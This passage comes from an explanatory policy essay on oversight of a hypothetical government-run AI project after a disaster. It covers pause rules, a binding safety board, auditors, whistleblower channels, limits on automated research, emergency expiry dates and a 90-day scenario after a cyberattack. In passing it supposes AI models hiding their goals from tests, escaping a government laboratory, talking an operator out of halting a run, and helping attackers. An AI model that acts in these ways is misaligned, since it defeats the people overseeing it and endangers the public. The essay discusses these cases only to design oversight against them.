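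Some failures might not be visible. At Windscale, instruments in the chimney could detect escaping radioactivity. No equivalent instrument can reliably detect hidden goals in a model, so a project could record a failure as a success. A government might then relax its oversight because nothing seemed wrong.

Nuclear inspectors can also compare a reactor with engineering standards based on decades of experience. Without such standards for AI, inspectors would mostly have to check whether a project had followed its procedures, such as running and reporting every planned test. Konisky and Teodoro found the biggest difference between public and private facilities in procedural duties like these.

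If the government took over after a private company caused a disaster, it might oversee the work very strictly at first. Its officials would have seen the harm and would have little reason to defend the company's decisions. But once the project had to deliver something, such as a system to protect the power grid from another attack, those officials would be responsible for both its deadlines and its safety, as the officials who ran Windscale were.

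A government that took over the AI industry in the name of safety would also be responsible for the next accident. Macmillan hid Penney's report because he was negotiating with the United States. If a model escaped from a government laboratory while the president was negotiating with China or asking Congress for money, the president could have just as strong a reason to keep the escape secret.

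## Which safeguards could be built in before or during a crisis

A president would find it much harder to hide an escaped model if engineers could stop the work themselves and auditors reported to Congress. Rules like these could make a national project's mistakes and abuses easier to catch while keeping the main benefit of a takeover, a single authority that can halt all frontier training. But most rules that could restrain a president need an act of Congress, and a takeover after a disaster would probably begin before Congress had voted on one.

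Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven "safety features" for a hypothetical US government project that has replaced private AGI development. She based them on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, and takes no view on whether the government should centralize AGI development. Many of the features come from nuclear power, aviation or intelligence, but nobody has tried the full set on an AI project.

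| What could go wrong | Safety feature |
|---|---|
| Leaders learn of a danger too late | Reporting rules, emergency alerts and a channel for dissent |
| Nobody can stop the work in time | Pause rules |
| The people who want results also decide what is safe | A board with binding powers |
| Managers understate the risk | Separate auditors and risk forecasters |
| Leaders misjudge a rival or mishandle a crisis | A division for intelligence and crisis planning |
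| Countries can't check each other's promises | A project to develop inspection methods |
| AI systems do research faster than people can check it | Limits on automated research |

### Warnings and pauses

Engineers working with a model will usually notice a danger before the president does. Hastings-Woodhouse wants them to report at regular intervals, whenever a model shows an ability on an agreed list, and each time effective computing power (computation adjusted for better training methods) grows by a set amount. When she wrote in 2025, OpenAI's safety policy required new tests at every doubling and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If reports followed the same schedules, a project would report six times over a 64-fold increase under OpenAI's rule and twice under Google DeepMind's.

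For urgent warnings, she suggests copying CRITIC, an alert system that American intelligence agencies have used since 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

Some warnings will come from people whose managers disagree with them. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, employees can take a safety concern to a three-person panel, ideally from outside their chain of command, and appeal the result. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a similar process in which a representative can speak for the employee, who stays anonymous. She also wants stronger legal protection. As of 2025, the law protected government contractors who reported "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, which is hard to prove when experts disagree about how dangerous a model is. Congress could instead protect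 anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

Ideally, any member of the technical staff could also halt a training run immediately, much as a Toyota worker can stop a production line. One designated person would carry out the instruction and would have no contact with the model, so the model could not talk them out of it. Whoever ordered the halt might have to justify it within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people.

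A spy or an overcautious employee could misuse this power, but the time limit keeps the delay short. If 500 people each had a 1% chance of raising a false alarm in a given month, the project would stop about five times a month. It would lose less than 1% of its training time if each stop lasted an hour, and about a sixth if each lasted a day.

Before important steps, such as using a new model internally, the technical team would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the step is safe enough. Without a convincing one, the work would stop. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more capable than those of 2025, so a project that followed her rules would probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time. A government that took over to slow development down could accept this, but one that had promised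 to beat China would be tempted to lower the standard.

### A board and auditors that can say no

A board of civilian technical experts would decide whether the project could train a larger model or use a new model for research. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board to judging technical safety and leave strategy to the rest of the government. Reversible decisions might need a simple majority, and riskier decisions a larger one.

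She suggests appointing members the same way as members of the safety board that oversees nuclear weapons plants. The president appoints up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. If a risky deployment needed a two-thirds vote of a five-member board, it would take four votes, so one party's three members could not approve it alone. Unlike the nuclear board, which can only make recommendations, the AI board would have binding powers under an act of Congress.

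After a merger, enough qualified members would be hard to find because the project might already employ most qualified people. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting from independent organizations such as METR, which would also have to supply some of the auditors.

The auditors would check whether the project was following its safety rules and whether the rules worked. A separate team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each stage but would not decide how to respond to that risk. Managers who wanted the project to continue would then find it harder to adjust the estimate until it justified continuing.

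Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US government agencies, already have some of the powers needed to oversee a government AI project, such as demanding records and taking complaints from whistleblowers. The Pentagon's inspector general reports to Congress twice a year through the defence secretary, and the public receives an unclassified version. Congress could create a special inspector general for the AI project, as it did for the reconstruction of Afghanistan.

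However, a determined president can remove watchdogs. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general in one night, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. That June, he dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A board's binding powers would do little to restrain the project if the president could replace any member who voted to stop it. Congress could require the project to pause automatically whenever the board had too few members to vote, so that dismissing them would delay the work.

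### Rivals, inspections and automated research

Several scientists on the Manhattan Project later concluded that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made them accept too much risk. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore proposes that a separate office assess China's progress, because the people building AGI could use an exaggerated threat to justify going faster. The same office would prepare detailed plans for crises such as a threatened attack, the theft of model weights or an attempted coup by people inside the project. If the project paused because of a serious danger, the plan would be to tell China, show evidence of the danger if possible, and seek a treaty.

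Another team would develop the inspection methods that a treaty would need. It could work in a national laboratory outside the secret part of the project, so its staff would need less stringent security clearances and could cooperate with foreign researchers. American and Soviet scientists did something similar in 1988, when they jointly tested ways to measure underground nuclear explosions. One idea for AI is to build limits into the chips so that they will not join a large cluster or run without a licence. Researchers have estimated that one version could reach the prototype stage after 18 months of concerted work. The prototype would come too late for the first months after a disaster unless the work had started earlier.

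The last safety feature limits how much AI systems may speed up the project's own research. If they made it thirty times faster, people might need to do at least thirty times as much checking to keep up. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a hard limit on the speed-up and board-approved limits on what the systems may decide for themselves. She also wants the project to prepare a list of safety problems for them to work on. The speed-up limit would restrict a project started in 2026 from its first day, because the leading developers already use AI for much of their research.

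These features mainly address loss of control and misuse. Hastings-Woodhouse mostly excludes the danger of power concentration from her study, although she includes a contingency plan for an internal coup.

### Designs that leave some power outside

A merged project could keep some competition by having several teams. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a separate team for each approach to safety research, because nobody knows which will work. Rival teams could also look for faults in one another's models. But all the teams would have the same leaders, who could silence a critic, and Forethought warns that the teams might still race one another.

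Limiting a state monopoly to training and testing the largest models, and letting private companies adapt and sell them, would leave more power outside government. Forethought also suggests making a leading developer sell the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. If a national project followed this rule and its effective computing power grew tenfold each year, private companies would be about a year behind, too far to race it but still able to understand its work and challenge its claims. The drawback is that every buyer would be another target for thieves, and a year-old model could still be dangerous.

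Outside testers with security clearances could check the newest models without receiving the weights. Wasil and colleagues propose placing inspectors inside AI companies, and these inspectors could do the testing and stay on after a takeover. They would need a protected way to report their findings to members of Congress cleared to read secret reports, even if the project's leaders objected.

### Whether emergency powers shrink again

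In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that American government grew in the 20th century largely through crises. It gained powers quickly in each emergency and gave some up afterwards, but stayed larger than it would have been without the crisis. This pattern is known as the ratchet effect.

In *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, Higgs (2009) explains why emergency powers last. The public demands action before most people know what should be done, so officials and lobbyists bring out plans they could not pass in normal times. The resulting programmes create jobs and contracts, and the people who benefit fight hard to keep them. An agency can also be given a new purpose. During the First World War, the government set up a corporation to build merchant ships, and afterwards turned it into a state-owned shipping line. Voters get used to the new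 powers, and court rulings from the emergency become precedents.

The evidence for the ratchet is mixed. Holcombe (1993), in *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, examined federal spending since 1800. After he adjusted for war-related spending and for the way each year's figure depends on the last, only the ratchets of the First World War and the Great Depression remained clear. Econlib's *Government Spending* argues that an older theory, in which wars leave spending permanently higher, cannot explain why spending was stable for a long period before 1929 or grew steadily after 1953. Higgs can reply that he is mainly interested in the range of things a government controls, which spending figures measure poorly. But that range is much harder to measure than spending, so his theory is harder to test.

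Critics also object that Higgs treats almost any growth in government as a loss. A Lawfare article argues that governments can, in narrow circumstances, legitimately use emergency powers to make lasting changes. If a disaster revealed a danger that would last for decades, the country might need permanent controls on frontier training.

The Defense Production Act fits Higgs's pattern fairly well. Congress let the power to requisition property expire after three years but has renewed other parts of the act more than fifty times. The AIG rescue does not fit, because the government sold its shares within about four years.

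Higgs's explanation also suggests that some parts of a government takeover of AI developers would outlast others. The armed forces and their contractors would fight to keep their access to the project's models. Limits on training would have fewer determined defenders, because they would benefit everyone a little but heavily burden a few powerful organizations. The government could therefore keep its control over AI long after it had dropped the safety rules that justified the takeover.

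### Expiry dates

Higgs recommends that every emergency measure expire within about two years. The Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies* proposes the same maximum for any emergency a president declares. The Cato Institute wants emergency declarations to lapse after about 20 days, and emergency economic powers after 90, unless Congress approves them.

Existing limits on emergency powers have not worked well. The Brennan Center's *Emergency Powers* lists the safeguards in the law that governs national emergencies. An emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, Congress must meet every six months to consider ending it, and Congress could originally end it without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress could not bypass the president in this way, so it now usually needs two-thirds of both houses to overrule a president. The emergency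 that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force in 2025.

Requiring a legislative vote does not always help. Israel's parliament can review the country's state of emergency every year, but *Permanent Emergency* describes how renewal has become routine. After the September 11 attacks, Congress set an expiry date for sixteen of the government's new surveillance powers. It made fourteen of them permanent in 2006, and the other two lapsed in 2020.

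In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a stronger rule, that each renewal would need a larger majority than the last. If a renewal required 70% of the Senate, for example, 31 of the 100 senators could end the emergency.

For AI, what happens when the power expires also matters. If a 90-day ban on frontier training lapsed, the companies could resume the next morning, whether or not anyone had fixed the cause of the disaster. Congress could instead put the expiry date on the project's permission to train new models. If Congress then deadlocked over renewal, the project would have to stop training new models, and its safety rules would stay in force.

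### Could a powerful project ignore the rules?

Forethought objects that a project with enough power could ignore any of these designs. For example, a board's vote to stop a training run has no effect unless someone turns off the machines.

One reply is to make the checks physical. MacAskill's design for an international project, described in Forethought's note, uses shared kill switches and divides the encrypted model weights among several countries. A national project could split its keys with the board and a court. Private cloud companies could also keep running the data centres, so the project's leaders would need the cooperation of people they did not employ. But the American government would still have more power over all of these people than over foreign ministers.

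Another safeguard is to stop the project from becoming that powerful. Forethought thinks that outside oversight, cheap access to models nearly as good as the best, and compulsory sales of older weights could make it very unlikely that a leading developer gains a decisive advantage over everyone else, if governments carry out these measures well. Limits on automated research would also help, because a project that needs thousands of people cannot easily ignore all of them. These measures have to be in place early, because the project's leaders would have little reason to accept new limits once they could do without outside companies and most of their staff.

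### A 90-day order after a cyberattack

Suppose the blackout imagined earlier has just begun and Congress has renewed the Defense Production Act. The president declares a national emergency and orders every developer to stop training models above a certain size for 90 days. Federal officials move into the companies' offices to enforce the order.

Without a plan, the officials don't know which training runs are under way or who can stop them, so they rely on company executives to tell them. An engineer at one developer suspects that its newest model helped the attackers, but doesn't know whom to tell. Independent testers offer to help but wait months for security clearances. The armed forces ask for an exemption to train a model that can defend the grid, and the president grants it because nobody has decided who should review such requests. By day 90, investigators still disagree about the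 cause. The president extends the order, and the exempt military project is now the country's only frontier developer.

Wasil and colleagues recommend many of the preparations that could prevent this. The government would have an AI emergency unit, a hotline with trained staff, agreed triggers for action and regular drills, and each agency would know its responsibilities. The table adds other measures from the designs above.

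| Safeguard | Possible on day one, with a plan | What would still need a law |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | A drafted order and a named contact at each large data centre | Secure authority for a long halt |
| Warnings | A tested hotline | Full legal protection for the people who use it |
| Outside testing | Testers who already have clearances and agreements with developers | A right of access if the project refuses |
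| Board | Experts whose advice the president promises to follow | Power to overrule the president |
| Audit | Existing inspectors general with trained AI staff | A special inspector general for the project |
| Expiry | A 90-day limit in the order | A limit that the president cannot extend alone |

With these preparations, the engineer's warning reaches the emergency unit within an hour, and testers are examining the model the next day. The military's request goes to the advisory board, which might allow the armed forces to use an existing model but not to train a new one. The president could still overrule the board, but its members and Congress would probably find out.

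The government would then have 90 days to get the remaining safeguards through Congress. After September 11, Congress passed the airport screening law in ten weeks, a pace that would leave 20 days to spare. The Atomic Energy Act took almost a year, a pace that would require extending the order three times. A draft bill could save time, but Congress could avoid this delay altogether by passing a standby law before any disaster. That law would create the board, have its members confirmed in advance, and give them binding powers as soon as a president took control of frontier training.

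### The risk of having a plan ready

Higgs's account also suggests that preparing plans carries a risk, because officials in a crisis reach for the plans they already have. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks, and Higgs describes it as mostly provisions that the Justice Department had long wanted. A finished plan for a national AI project could therefore make a takeover safer, but also more likely.

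These effects can work against each other. Suppose that without a plan, as in the earlier example, there is a 30% chance of a takeover that raises the later existential risk from 10% to 13%, so the disaster adds 0.9 percentage points. If a plan raised the chance of a takeover to 50% but cut the risk under one only to 12%, the disaster would add 1.0 point, slightly more than without the plan. If the plan cut the risk under a takeover to 9%, the disaster would instead lower the total risk by half a point. These numbers are invented, but a plan that makes a harmful takeover more likely and only slightly safer can be worse than no plan.

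Governments can reduce this danger by first making preparations that are useful even without a takeover. A hotline, testers with security clearances and a practised way to stop a training run would help a regulator as much as the head of a national project. Officials who could find and stop a dangerous model within a day would also have less reason to seize the companies.
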